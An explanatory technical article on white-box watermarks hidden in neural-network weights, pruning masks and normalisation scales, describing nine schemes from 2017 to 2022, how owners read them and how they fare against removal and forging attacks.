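# Nine white-box watermarks for neural networks, 2017 to 2022, and how they withstand removal attacks

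## What a white-box watermark is and how its removal is measured

A white-box watermark is a secret message that the owner of a neural network hides in its weights or internal signals to prove later that a suspect model is a stolen copy. It is called "white-box" because reading the message requires access to the full contents of the suspect model, not only its answers. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues proposed the first such scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Eight more schemes, published between 2019 and 2022, changed where the message sits and how the owner reads it. The designers of all nine claimed that the message would withstand at least some of the known ways of removing it. Testing such a claim requires an agreed definition of when a damaged message counts as lost, and that definition is not fully settled.

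### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through a series of layers, each a set of neurons that work in parallel. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the neurons of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input.

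Networks that process images rely mostly on convolutional layers. In these layers, a neuron's weights form a filter, a small block of numbers that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights each time. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in each of 64 incoming channels has 576 weights, and a layer of 64 such filters has 36,864.

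After a convolutional layer, most modern networks have a normalisation layer, which speeds up training and tends to improve accuracy. For each channel it computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \, \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the scale γ and shift β are numbers that the network learns. In batch normalisation, the most widely used type, μ and σ come from the training data and no longer change once the model is in use. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, point out that even slight changes to these parameters can wreck a model's accuracy. This makes γ an attractive hiding place, since a thief who scrambles it at random will probably ruin the loot.

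### Why owners mark models

When Uchida and colleagues wrote, training a very deep image classifier took several weeks on the latest graphics processors, and developers were already posting finished models on public sites for others to adapt. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) adds that builders must also gather labelled data and find the right settings, and argues that the finished model needs protection as its builder's intellectual property. A watermark does not stop anyone from copying the model. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which tested eleven watermarking schemes against a large collection of attacks, regards detection as a deterrent because preventing theft outright is difficult.

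Black-box watermarks serve the same purpose, but the owner checks for them using only the model's outputs. The owner trains the model to give prearranged, odd answers to a small secret set of inputs, such as abstract pictures with randomly chosen labels. Later the owner sends those inputs to the suspect model and checks its answers. This works even when the suspect model runs on somebody else's server and the owner can't inspect its parameters. However, this training can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

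A white-box watermark does not require the model to give unusual answers, but reading it requires the suspect model's weights. These are easy to obtain if a copy circulates publicly. For other cases, *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) relays a suggestion from the designers of the DeepIPR scheme that the owner first gather evidence through black-box queries, then gain access to the weights with the help of law enforcement. Several of the nine schemes include a black-box part for this reason, but the owner has to use the white-box part to settle the dispute.

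### Hiding and reading a message

The owner begins with a signature, a secret string of bits, and trains the network on two objectives at once:

$$L' = L + \lambda L_{\mathrm{wmk}}$$

Here L is the ordinary loss on the task. The watermark loss L_wmk is large when the message that the owner would read from the network differs from the signature, and small when the two agree. The factor λ sets how hard training pushes towards the message; Uchida and colleagues used 0.01. For the watermark loss, both they and the designers of DeepSigns chose binary cross-entropy,

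$$L_{\mathrm{wmk}} = -\sum_j \big[\, s_j \log y_j + (1-s_j)\log(1-y_j) \,\big]$$

in which s_j is the j-th bit of the signature and y_j is a number between 0 and 1 that the reading procedure computes just before rounding it to a bit. If s_j is 1, only the first term counts, and the loss falls as y_j rises towards 1.

Training can satisfy both objectives because a deep network usually has more weights than its task requires. Many different settings of those weights do the task about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also encodes the signature.

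Reading the message back is called extraction. Yan and colleagues describe it in a general form that fits all nine schemes. The owner selects certain weights or activations, transforms them (often by averaging and then multiplying by a secret matrix), and turns each resulting number into a bit according to which side of a threshold it falls on. Suppose the selected weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and the secret matrix's row for the first bit is 1, 0.4 and −2. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is negative, so the first bit is 0. Real schemes may combine hundreds of weights for each bit, but they also take each number from a set position in the network.

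In their 2023 paper, Yan and colleagues require a scheme to have at least fidelity, reliability and robustness. Fidelity means that the mark should reduce the model's performance as little as possible. When Lukas and colleagues measured this, most schemes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, though DeepSigns lowered it by more than three on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million training images. Reliability means that verification should confidently identify the owner's model and its altered copies, and confidently reject everybody else's models. Rouhani and colleagues treat avoiding false alarms as a separate requirement, which they call "integrity". Robustness means that the message should survive deliberate attempts to remove it, and that a thief should find it hard to add a rival message.

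Robustness is of little use without reliability, because a procedure that reported a match for every model would never miss a stolen copy but would also flag every model that wasn't stolen. Lukas and colleagues make this point about watermarks that carry only a yes or a no. A similar problem arises with multi-bit schemes, because the owner must decide how many bits can be wrong before the result no longer counts as a match.

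### What an attack costs

The attacker in these studies has the stolen model, including its weights, and can change any part of it. The attacker tries to make watermark extraction fail while keeping the model useful. Yan and colleagues measure how much accuracy the model loses and how much computing, data and knowledge of the watermarking scheme the attack requires.

Accuracy matters because a thief gains nothing from a model that no longer works. Lukas and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. Computing time matters because a thief who needs as much of it as the original training took might as well have trained a model honestly. In their tests, the original training took about 1 hour for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 100 hours for ImageNet, on a single graphics processor. They call an attack fast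 if it needs less than a quarter of the original training time, and slow if it needs more than three quarters.

Owners usually keep their training sets private, but the studies differ in how much of this data they give the attacker. Lukas and colleagues gave attackers who modify a stolen model a third of the training data, whereas both papers by Yan and colleagues sought attacks that need none. Lukas and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows which scheme the owner chose but not its settings. Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the scheme, since the owner normally reveals it only when a dispute begins. A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence against a scheme if it needed few resources, while a failed attack is more informative if the attacker had ample resources.

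The designers of watermarks mostly test against a few standard attacks:

- Fine-tuning continues the training for a while on the task loss alone. The weights drift, and nothing holds the message in place any longer.
- Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Engineers also do this for honest reasons, to make a model smaller and faster.
- In overwriting, the attacker embeds a second watermark by the owner's own method and hopes that it destroys the first. This takes knowledge of the scheme.
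- Distillation trains a second network to imitate the outputs of the stolen one. The new network need not share the old one's structure, but the attacker pays for a good deal of training and usually needs suitable data.
- Forging, or an ambiguity attack, leaves the original message where it is. The attacker constructs a rival key or signature that also passes verification.

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) introduced forging to the debate about neural networks, drawing on older work on image watermarks. A forger can leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust only the key until it extracts a signature he has chosen. He and the true owner can then each present apparent proof of ownership. Because the true owner's signature remains fully readable, counting damaged bits cannot detect the forgery.

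Yan and colleagues devised attacks that rewrite the network so that it still gives its original output for every input, but the owner's procedure can no longer recover the signature. These attacks fit none of the descriptions above.

### Counting wrong bits

Extraction returns a string of bits from any network, marked or not, as long as the selected numbers have the expected shape. The bit error rate (BER) is the share of those bits that differ from the signature. A freshly marked model has a BER of 0%. A model with no connection to the owner should match about half the bits by chance, giving a BER of about 50%. An attacker does not want a BER far above 50%, because at 100% the owner can recover the signature by flipping every bit.

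The owner needs a decision threshold between 0% and 50%, the BER below which a suspect model counts as a copy. Both papers by Yan and colleagues used the message "this is my signature", which has 20 characters including spaces, or 160 bits at 8 bits each. If the bits from an unrelated model behave like 160 independent tosses of a fair coin, 80 of them will be wrong on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. For about 7% of such models, 70 or fewer bits will be wrong, so a threshold of about 44% would wrongly count those models as copies. To reduce false alarms to one in a million, the owner could allow at most 49 wrong bits, a threshold of about 31%.

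Longer messages allow a higher BER threshold for the same risk of a false alarm. Greedy Residuals, one of the nine schemes, encrypts the owner's text into 256 bits. At that length, a threshold of about 35% gives a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm.

The coin-toss model may not hold for real unmarked networks, because the bits that a given key extracts from them may be biased or correlated. Lukas and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting a threshold, so they derived one from measurements. They generated 100 random keys of 100 bits each and applied every key to 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then fitted a normal distribution to the number of matching bits and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would pass 5% of the time. Yan and colleagues used this approach for the nine white-box schemes and published the thresholds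 below, but did not state how many keys or unmarked models they used. The last column is calculated using the rescaling explained after the table.

| Scheme | Decision threshold (BER) | Rescaled BER of a purely random string |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery Verification | 34.50% | 72.5% |
| IPR-GAN | 41.96% | 59.6% |
| DeepSigns | 42.68% | 58.6% |
| RIGA | 42.74% | 58.5% |
| Greedy Residuals | 43.77% | 57.1% |
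| Uchida et al. | 43.86% | 57.0% |
| Passport-aware Normalization | 45.79% | 54.6% |
| IPR-IC | 46.22% | 54.1% |
| DeepIPR | 46.26% | 54.0% |

Eight of the nine thresholds lie within about five points of one another and close to 43.5%, the threshold that would give a 5% false-alarm rate for 160 bits if each bit were a fair coin toss. Lottery Verification is the exception. Its message is a QR code, so there is less reason to expect an unrelated model's bits to behave like fair coin tosses.

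The threshold depends on the experiment as well as the scheme. Lukas and colleagues report shares of matching bits; converted to BER, their threshold for DeepSigns was 47.46% on CIFAR-10 but 41.52% on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues obtained 42.68% for the same scheme on a CIFAR-10 model. An owner would therefore have to measure the threshold separately for each model they want to protect.

A 5% false-alarm rate is too lax for an accusation of theft, because someone who checked twenty unrelated models would wrongly accuse one of them on average. It also makes watermarks look more robust in attack experiments, since the attacker has to push the BER past 42% or 46% instead of past 31%. A scheme that fails by these thresholds would therefore also fail by stricter ones, but surviving by them is weaker evidence of robustness. For example, if an attack leaves 35% of a 160-bit message wrong, most of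 the published thresholds count the watermark as intact, although chance alone would produce a match that good in about one in 10,000 unrelated models. That may be convincing in a single dispute, but the rate is still about 100 times higher than one in a million.

Different thresholds also make raw error rates hard to compare. A BER of 40% means removal for Lottery Verification and survival for DeepIPR. Yan and colleagues therefore rescale each result by the scheme's own threshold θ:

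$$\text{rescaled BER} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.5}{\theta}\times \text{BER}\right)$$

A raw BER equal to the threshold becomes 50%, and a scaled BER above 50% counts as removal. A raw BER of 40% becomes 58% for Lottery Verification and 43% for DeepIPR. Lukas and colleagues apply the same scaling to matching bits instead of errors.

Rescaled figures are easy to misread because 50% marks the threshold rather than chance. A rescaled 55% corresponds to a raw BER of 51% for DeepIPR, about what chance would give, but only 38% for Lottery Verification, where most of the bits are still correct. The 2022 paper by Yan and colleagues reports raw BER and counts an attack as successful when it is within a small margin of 50%. Its figures have to be converted before they can be compared with the rescaled ones from 2023.

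### The nine schemes

Yan and colleagues sort the schemes by where the message is stored. Five are weight-based: the original scheme by Uchida and colleagues, RIGA (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019), Greedy Residuals (Liu, Weng and Zhu), IPR-GAN (Ong and colleagues) and Lottery Verification (Chen and colleagues). DeepSigns and IPR-IC (Lim and colleagues) are activation-based, which means that the owner feeds in chosen inputs and reads the resulting activations.

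The remaining two use passports, which are secret inputs used to compute a normalisation layer's γ and β. The model works properly only with the right passport. *CHIP* (2025), a more recent passport scheme, credits DeepIPR with introducing the idea. In *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) then sought a version that doesn't change the network's structure and reduces performance less. The publication years in the table obscure this order because DeepIPR's journal article came out two years after the preprint.

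The last column gives the kind of model that Yan and colleagues marked when they tested each scheme.

| Scheme | Authors | First appearance and publication | Where the message sits | Type of model protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | Uchida and colleagues | January 2017; published 2017 | Averaged filter weights of a convolutional layer | Image classifier |
| DeepSigns | Rouhani and colleagues | April 2018; published 2019 | Mean activations of a hidden layer on chosen inputs | Image classifier |
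| Passport-aware Normalization | Zhang and colleagues | October 2020; published 2020 | Scales γ computed from a passport in a separate branch | Image classifier |
| DeepIPR | Fan and colleagues | September 2019; journal version 2021 | Signs of scales γ computed from a passport | Image classifier |
| RIGA | Wang and Kerschbaum | October 2019; published 2021 | Filter weights, read by a small trained network | Image classifier (faces) |
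| Greedy Residuals | Liu, Weng and Zhu | Published 2021 | Largest values among averaged filter weights | Image classifier |
| IPR-GAN | Ong and colleagues | Published 2021 | Signs of the scales γ in normalisation layers | Image generator |
| Lottery Verification | Chen and colleagues | Published 2021 | Pattern of kept and pruned weights | Pruned image classifier |
| IPR-IC | Lim and colleagues | Published 2022 | Signs of the hidden state in a recurrent network | Image-captioning model |

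## Schemes that hide the message in filter weights or pruning masks

Uchida et al., RIGA and Greedy Residuals store the message in the values of filter weights, while Lottery Verification stores it in the pattern of weights that remain after pruning. Uchida et al.'s 2017 scheme is the simplest of the four. RIGA differs from it in how the owner turns the weights into bits, and Greedy Residuals differs in which weights carry the message.

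### Averaged filters and a secret matrix

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array. If each of L filters covers S × S positions in D incoming channels, the array holds S × S × D × L numbers. Uchida and colleagues average this array over the L filters:

$$\bar{W}_{ijk} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{ijkl}$$

Here i and j give the position inside the filter, k the incoming channel and l the filter. The result is an average filter with M = S × S × D numbers, which the owner writes as a list w. In most of the experiments, the watermarked layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights, so averaging reduced 36,864 weights to 576 means.

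They chose this average because the order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two filters, along with the matching weights in the next layer, changes neither the network's output nor the average. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes the step in the same way. Yan and colleagues, however, call it "channel-level averaging", which could be read as averaging over the D incoming channels. Each filter would then have its own set of numbers, and reordering the filters would reorder those numbers. The original formula rules this reading out. The difference matters because researchers disagree about whether the mark survives a reordering of neurons.

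The owner's key is a secret matrix X with one row for each bit of the signature and one column for each mean. To read bit j, the owner multiplies the means by the numbers in row j, adds up the products and checks the sign:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a layer might have two filters of three weights each, (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.6, 0). Their average is (0.4, −0.4, 0.2). If the rows of X are (0.5, −1, 1) and (1, 2, 0.5), multiplying the average by each row entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8 for the first row and 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.3 for the second. The owner reads the positive sum as 1 and the negative sum as 0.

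If the signature is 11, training has to correct the second bit. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), squeezes the two sums into numbers between 0 and 1, here y₁ = 0.69 and y₂ = 0.43, and these go into the cross-entropy loss. Differentiating that loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{wmk}}}{\partial w_i} = \sum_j (y_j - s_j)\,X_{ji}$$

so each bit affects the means in proportion to how far y is from the right answer. In the example, the loss falls fastest if the three means rise in the proportions 0.73, 0.84 and 0.60. A step of a fifth of those amounts changes the average filter to about (0.55, −0.23, 0.32). The sums are now 0.825 and 0.25, and both bits read 1.

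Every filter counts equally in the average, so the watermark loss shifts the corresponding weights of all the filters by the same amount. The task loss can still make the filters differ as much as the task requires.

The matrix X stays fixed throughout, and its design turned out to matter a great deal. Uchida and colleagues compared three kinds on CIFAR-10 with a 256-bit message:

| Secret matrix | Each bit depends on | Test error | Watermark loss after training |
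|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | One mean | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | The difference between two means | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | All the means, with random multipliers | 7.97% | 0.000476 |

The message in these tests was all ones. With the direct matrix, every selected mean therefore had to become clearly positive, and many of the layer's weights clustered near 2, which anyone who plotted them would notice. The random matrix spreads each bit thinly over all 576 means. With this matrix, an all-ones message is no easier to embed than any other, because reversing the signs in a row of X exchanges 0 and 1 for that bit. The designers used the random matrix from then on.

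The watermark loss also indicates how firmly the message is embedded. The published losses must be averages per bit, because an unmarked network scored about 1.07, and guessing on 256 bits would total more than 170. An average of 0.000476 corresponds to a weighted sum about 7.6 from zero, whereas the sums in an unmarked network are typically about 2 from zero. Later changes to the weights would have to move a typical bit's sum by more than 7 to flip the bit.

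Uchida and colleagues expected pruning to do little harm, because it normally removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the sums used to read the message. In their tests, the message survived both fine-tuning and heavy pruning. They warned that network morphism, which rebuilds a network with a different structure but the same function, might make the watermark impossible to detect, and left the question for later work.

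"Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks" also reports an attempt to mark a finished model by editing its weights directly, without the task loss. Getting every bit right this way raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%. An owner can avoid this increase by fine-tuning the model with the watermark loss added. The model's own predictions can replace labelled data, so a company that hosts models could mark them on the builders' behalf.

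The method limits the length of the message. If the message has more bits than there are means, training has to satisfy more conditions than it has numbers to adjust, and either the watermark loss or the test error goes up. Uchida and colleagues suggested replacing the single matrix multiplication with a network of several layers.

### A trained extractor and a detector

When they designed *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum were mainly worried about overwriting, which they had already used to remove the 2017 mark. They argue that an attacker's random matrix is likely to be very similar to the owner's at some bit positions, so that the new message replaces the old one there. This explanation is doubtful, because two random rows of 576 numbers have a typical correlation of only about 0.04, and close matches are very unlikely. Crowding seems a better explanation, since 256 old bits and 256 new ones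 place 512 conditions on 576 means. It would also fit Uchida and colleagues' finding that overwriting did less damage in layers with more means.

The remedy was a more complicated reading procedure. The owner feeds the weights of the chosen layer into an extractor, a small network with three fully connected layers that outputs the message. For a convolutional layer, the input consists of averaged filter weights, as in the 2017 scheme. The secret key is now the extractor's weights, θ. The embedded message was either 256 random bits or a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels.

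Training alternates between the extractor and the model it is meant to protect. The extractor's step is

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(m, F_{\mathrm{ext}}(w;\theta)\big) + d\big(m_r, F_{\mathrm{ext}}(w_{\mathrm{non}};\theta)\big)$$

where m is the owner's message, w the weights of the marked layer, and d a measure of the difference between two messages (cross-entropy for bits, mean squared error for pictures). The first term trains the extractor to output m when it receives the marked weights. On its own, this term would have a useless solution, an extractor that ignores its input and outputs m for every network in the world. The second term prevents this. It uses weights w_non from unmarked models and trains the extractor to output a different random message m_r for each of them.

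A training step on the protected model then reduces both the task loss and the difference between m and the extractor's current output. Because both networks adjust, the output converges to m quickly, and the message can be much longer than a fixed matrix would allow. A colour logo of that size contains 49,152 numbers. Some of this capacity probably belongs to the extractor, though, because a network that has learned to output a particular logo must store much of the picture in its own weights. The marked model may supply little more than the input that triggers that output.

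A trained key might also extract the message from a model it doesn't belong to. To test this, the designers marked two models with the same logo, using identical structures, data and settings, and then applied the first model's extractor to the second model. It produced an extremely blurred picture in which the logo was barely recognisable, if at all. This suggests that accidental matches are unlikely, but a dishonest claimant could still forge a match by training an extractor on somebody else's finished model. To guard against forged keys, the designers propose that the owner make a cryptographic commitment to the key and have it timestamped.

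The other half of RIGA deals with concealment. Uchida and colleagues had compared the weights of marked and unmarked networks and concluded that the random matrix did not significantly alter their distribution. Wang and Kerschbaum put the 2017 scheme to a harder test. They trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights. It was soon right more than 95% of the time, which shows that the mark leaves a recognisable trace. A real thief would probably do worse, because the test assumed access to the training data, the exact structure of the model and the location of the mark.

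To remove the trace, RIGA trains a second auxiliary network, the detector, alongside the model. The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the "samples" are simply the model's current weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\theta_d} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log F_{\mathrm{det}}(w_{\mathrm{non}};\theta_d)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-F_{\mathrm{det}}(w;\theta_d)\big)\big]$$

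F_det is the detector's estimate that a set of weights comes from an unmarked model, and θ_d stands for the detector's own weights. Training the detector raises this expression, and training the model lowers it. The model's full loss is therefore

$$L' = L + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{wmk}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{det}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{det}} = -\log F_{\mathrm{det}}(w;\theta_d)$$

with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.1 in the designers' experiments. With this extra term, a classifier that looked for marked models rarely got more than 60% right, where guessing would get 50%.

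The designers sort the weights before passing them to the detector, because the neurons in a layer can be reordered without affecting the output, so their order adds no useful information and only makes detection harder. The extractor receives the weights in their original order. The designers don't explain this choice, but sorting would probably make extraction harder. A sorted list preserves only the values that occur in the layer, and the detector term pushes those same values to look ordinary, which conflicts with using them to carry the message. If the order is kept, the message can also depend on where each value sits. For example, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3) are identical after sorting, but an extractor that receives them unsorted can give a different answer for each. However, extraction then depends on an order that, as the designers point out, makes no difference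 to how the network behaves.

RIGA also takes a lot of computation to set up. Its designers trained 500 unmarked models for each of their three tasks to supply w_non. This is feasible for a digit recogniser, but for an ImageNet model that takes 100 hours to train, as in the tests by Lukas and colleagues, the owner would need 50,000 hours on a single graphics processor before marking a model.

### Keeping only the largest weights

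Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, took the opposite approach and simplified the reading procedure. Their scheme has no secret matrix and no extractor network. Yan and colleagues write the extraction as

$$s' = T_h\Big(\mathrm{Avg}\big(\mathrm{Greedy}(\mathrm{AvgPool}(\hat{w}))\big)\Big)$$

and the owner works through it from the inside out. First the owner flattens the chosen layer's weights ŵ into a single line and replaces each group of neighbouring weights with its mean, an operation called average pooling. The pooled values form a matrix. In each row, the owner keeps a share η of the values, choosing those furthest from zero, and discards the rest. What remains are the "residuals" in the scheme's name. The owner then averages the residuals, and T_h turns each average into a bit according to its sign.

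Suppose a row of pooled values is (0.6, −0.2, −0.3, −0.25) and η is 0.5, as in Yan and colleagues' reproduction of the scheme. The two values furthest from zero, 0.6 and −0.3, average 0.15, so the bit is 1. The average of the whole row is slightly negative, which would have made the bit 0. During training, the watermark loss moves each average to the side of zero that the signature requires.

Liu and colleagues select only a few important weights because changing fewer weights should do less harm to the model's accuracy, and because important weights should be more stable under attack, since they carry much of what the model has learned. According to Yan and colleagues, the designers confirmed through comparisons that the selected weights were more stable than the full set. The selection should also help against pruning, which removes the smallest weights first, because these are less likely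 to have a large effect on the values that the owner keeps.

Average pooling also helps a watermark survive fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts neighbouring weights in random directions, the shifts partly cancel, and the mean of n weights moves only about 1/√n as far as a single weight would. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes a newer scheme that uses average pooling to become more resistant to fine-tuning and pruning.

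The scheme has no secret key, which is meant to prevent forgery. The procedure reads a fixed string from a given layer with given settings, so a forger has nothing like the matrix X to adjust. But an attacker who knows the scheme can work out which weights the owner will use, which is one reason Yao and colleagues consider it weak against overwriting.

The encryption that turns the owner's text into 256 bits ties the string to a particular person. In a public-key system such as RSA, each person has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may use. The owner transforms a statement of identity with the private key and embeds the result. In a dispute, a judge applies the public key to the extracted bits. If this recovers the original statement, only the holder of the private key could have produced those bits, assuming the key is strong enough.

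This check works only if every bit is right. RSA treats the whole string as one large number, raises it to a power and keeps the remainder after division by another large number. Changing a single bit almost always gives an unrelated result, so the judge sees gibberish instead of a slightly misspelt name. If each of the 256 bits had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only about 8% of the time. The owner could try to repair the string by flipping bits and testing each result. A computer can easily check the 256 ways to flip one bit and the 32,640 ways to flip two, but there are about 175 million ways to flip four, and the number grows rapidly with each additional flip.

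The owner can instead compare the extracted bits with a stored copy of the encrypted string and apply the scheme's decision threshold. This tolerates many more errors, but the evidence is then statistical, and the owner needs some other way to show that the stored copy existed before the dispute.

### A QR code in the pruning pattern

In *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to protect a different kind of asset, called a "winning ticket". The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a much smaller one, the winning ticket, that can reach the same accuracy when trained by itself from the same starting weights. The ticket is described by a mask with the same shape as the network's weights, which has a 1 for every weight that stays and a 0 for every weight that pruning removes. Multiplying the weights by the mask produces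 the pruned network.

Finding a good ticket takes many rounds of training, pruning and retraining. ResNet-20, an image classifier, needed 15 rounds on CIFAR-10. The resulting ticket kept 19.4% of the weights and reached an accuracy of 91.66%, compared with 91.67% for the full network. The larger ResNet-18 needed 27 rounds, and its ticket kept only 1.2% of the weights, with an accuracy of 93.60% instead of 93.67%. These tickets take little computation to run, but finding them took a lot, and most of it went into the mask.

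Chen and colleagues write the owner's signature into the mask as a QR code, which is already a grid of zeros and ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner generates a QR code from the signature and strips out the large corner squares and other standard patterns that help a scanner find the code. Without them, the code is hard to distinguish from the rest of the mask.
2. The owner reduces each layer's four-dimensional mask to a flat grid. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters, nine weights connect each incoming channel to each filter. The grid has a 1 for that pair if at least one of the nine weights remains, and a 0 if none does.
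3. The owner compares the code with the grids and picks the region that already matches it best, so that few entries have to change.
4. The owner changes the mask in that region until the flat grid equals the code. A 0 requires removing all nine weights. A 1 where no weight remains requires restoring some, which the owner does at random positions.

The owner then trains the pruned network in the ordinary way. This version needs no watermark loss because the message is already in place. In the designers' tests with two networks and two datasets, accuracy fell by at most 0.29 percentage points. To read the signature, the owner extracts the same region from the suspect model, flattens it as before, puts the standard patterns back and decodes the result.

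The designers expected this message to survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the values of the weights, while the message depends only on which weights exist. Pruning does change the mask, but they chose tickets already so sparse that removing another 1% of the weights would stop them from matching the full network. They also preferred to put the code in the early layers, which tend to keep more of their weights during pruning.

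Both arguments have gaps. Fine-tuning preserves the mask only if the attacker holds the removed weights at zero, because ordinary training would make them grow again and fill in the pattern. Chen and colleagues treat the return of removed weights as a separate "add-on" attack and propose that the owner first delete all weights below a certain size, which works as long as the revived weights are smaller than the genuine ones. For pruning, the designers counted a network as matching only if its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the original, but a thief might accept a larger loss, such as the five points that Lukas and colleagues allowed.

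The QR code can also repair some damage. Chen and colleagues note that level H, its strongest error-correction level, tolerates errors of up to 30%. This figure refers to codewords, which are groups of eight squares. The decoder repairs a whole codeword no matter how many of its squares are wrong. The smallest QR code has 21 × 21 squares and 26 codewords, of which level H can repair eight. It can therefore correct 64 wrong squares if they fill eight codewords, but not nine wrong squares in nine different codewords. Tampering with a mask is more likely to scatter the errors. If 5% of the squares were wrong at random, about nine codewords would contain an error on average, and decoding would often fail.

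The designers don't state which error-correction level they used. Their test message was the word "signature", and the smallest code holds at most seven lowercase letters at level H, so either the code was larger or the correction was weaker. Either way, decoding would fail long before the errors reached the scheme's decision threshold of 34.50%. An owner who relied on that threshold would have to compare the extracted pattern with the original square by square, without using the error correction.

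## Schemes that use normalisation layers, passports or activations

IPR-GAN, DeepIPR and Passport-aware Normalization link the signature to the scales γ of normalisation layers. These layers have only one scale per channel, so a thief who damages the signature should also damage the model. DeepSigns and IPR-IC put the signature in activations instead.

### Signs of the scales in an image generator

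In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks* (2021), Ong, Chan and colleagues introduced IPR-GAN to protect models that produce images, because earlier schemes covered only classifiers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator and a second network that judges its images, but IPR-GAN marks only the generator. They tried it on DCGAN, which turns random numbers into pictures, SRGAN, which enlarges small pictures, and CycleGAN, which translates one kind of picture into another.

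Each scale carries one bit, with a positive scale meaning 1 and a negative scale meaning 0. To set the signs, training adds a "sign loss", which Ong and colleagues adapted from DeepIPR:

$$L_{\mathrm{sign}} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \max(\gamma_0 - \gamma_i b_i,\ 0)$$

Here C is the number of channels, b_i is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, and γ₀ is a small positive margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1, the bit requires a positive scale, and the scale is currently −0.3. The term for that channel is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and its gradient pushes the scale upwards with constant force until the scale reaches 0.1 and the term becomes zero. Beyond the margin, only the task loss affects the scale's size. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks but never reaches zero.

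The designers embedded the word "EXAMPLE" in a DCGAN generator and published the resulting scales. The first eight were −0.50, 0.46, −0.42, −0.64, −0.25, 0.25, −0.61 and 0.57. With negative scales read as 0 and positive ones as 1, they give 01000101, the ASCII code for the letter E. All 56 scales that spell the word were at least 0.14 away from zero. The DCGAN generator has 448 scales in its normalisation layers, enough for 56 characters, and the CycleGAN generator has room for 656 characters.

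Scales usually start at 1 and many stay positive, so an unmarked generator may read as almost all ones under this procedure, rather than as random bits. "EXAMPLE" contains 36 zeros among its 56 bits, so a string of ones would have a BER of 64%. For the same reason, the message is poorly hidden. A thief who finds many strongly negative scales has reason to suspect a watermark, and can decode it without a key because the scales are ordinary stored parameters.

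The designers rely on the signs being hard to change, even for someone who knows them. Flipping the sign of γ turns γx̂ + β into −γx̂ + β, where x̂ is the standardised signal. If γ is 0.5 and β is 0, a strong signal of 2 used to give 1 and now gives −1, which ReLU turns into zero. A signal of −2, which ReLU used to block, now passes through as 1. The next layer receives roughly the inverse of the channel it was trained on, and in a generator the errors carry through to the pixels. When Ong and colleagues flipped 10% of the signs in DCGAN, its Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 26 to 91. They changed only the signs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a thief could compensate by also adjusting neighbouring parameters.

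Before reading the scales, the owner checks for a visible mark through the model's public interface. DCGAN normally receives 128 random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The owner sets five of them to −10, a value that practically never occurs by chance, and trains the generator to produce an image with a logo in one corner when it receives such inputs. The value has to be unusual, because when the designers used 0 instead, the generator failed to separate the trigger from ordinary inputs and its Fréchet inception distance rose to 276. For SRGAN and CycleGAN, which take pictures as input, the trigger is a patch of noise pasted onto the picture.

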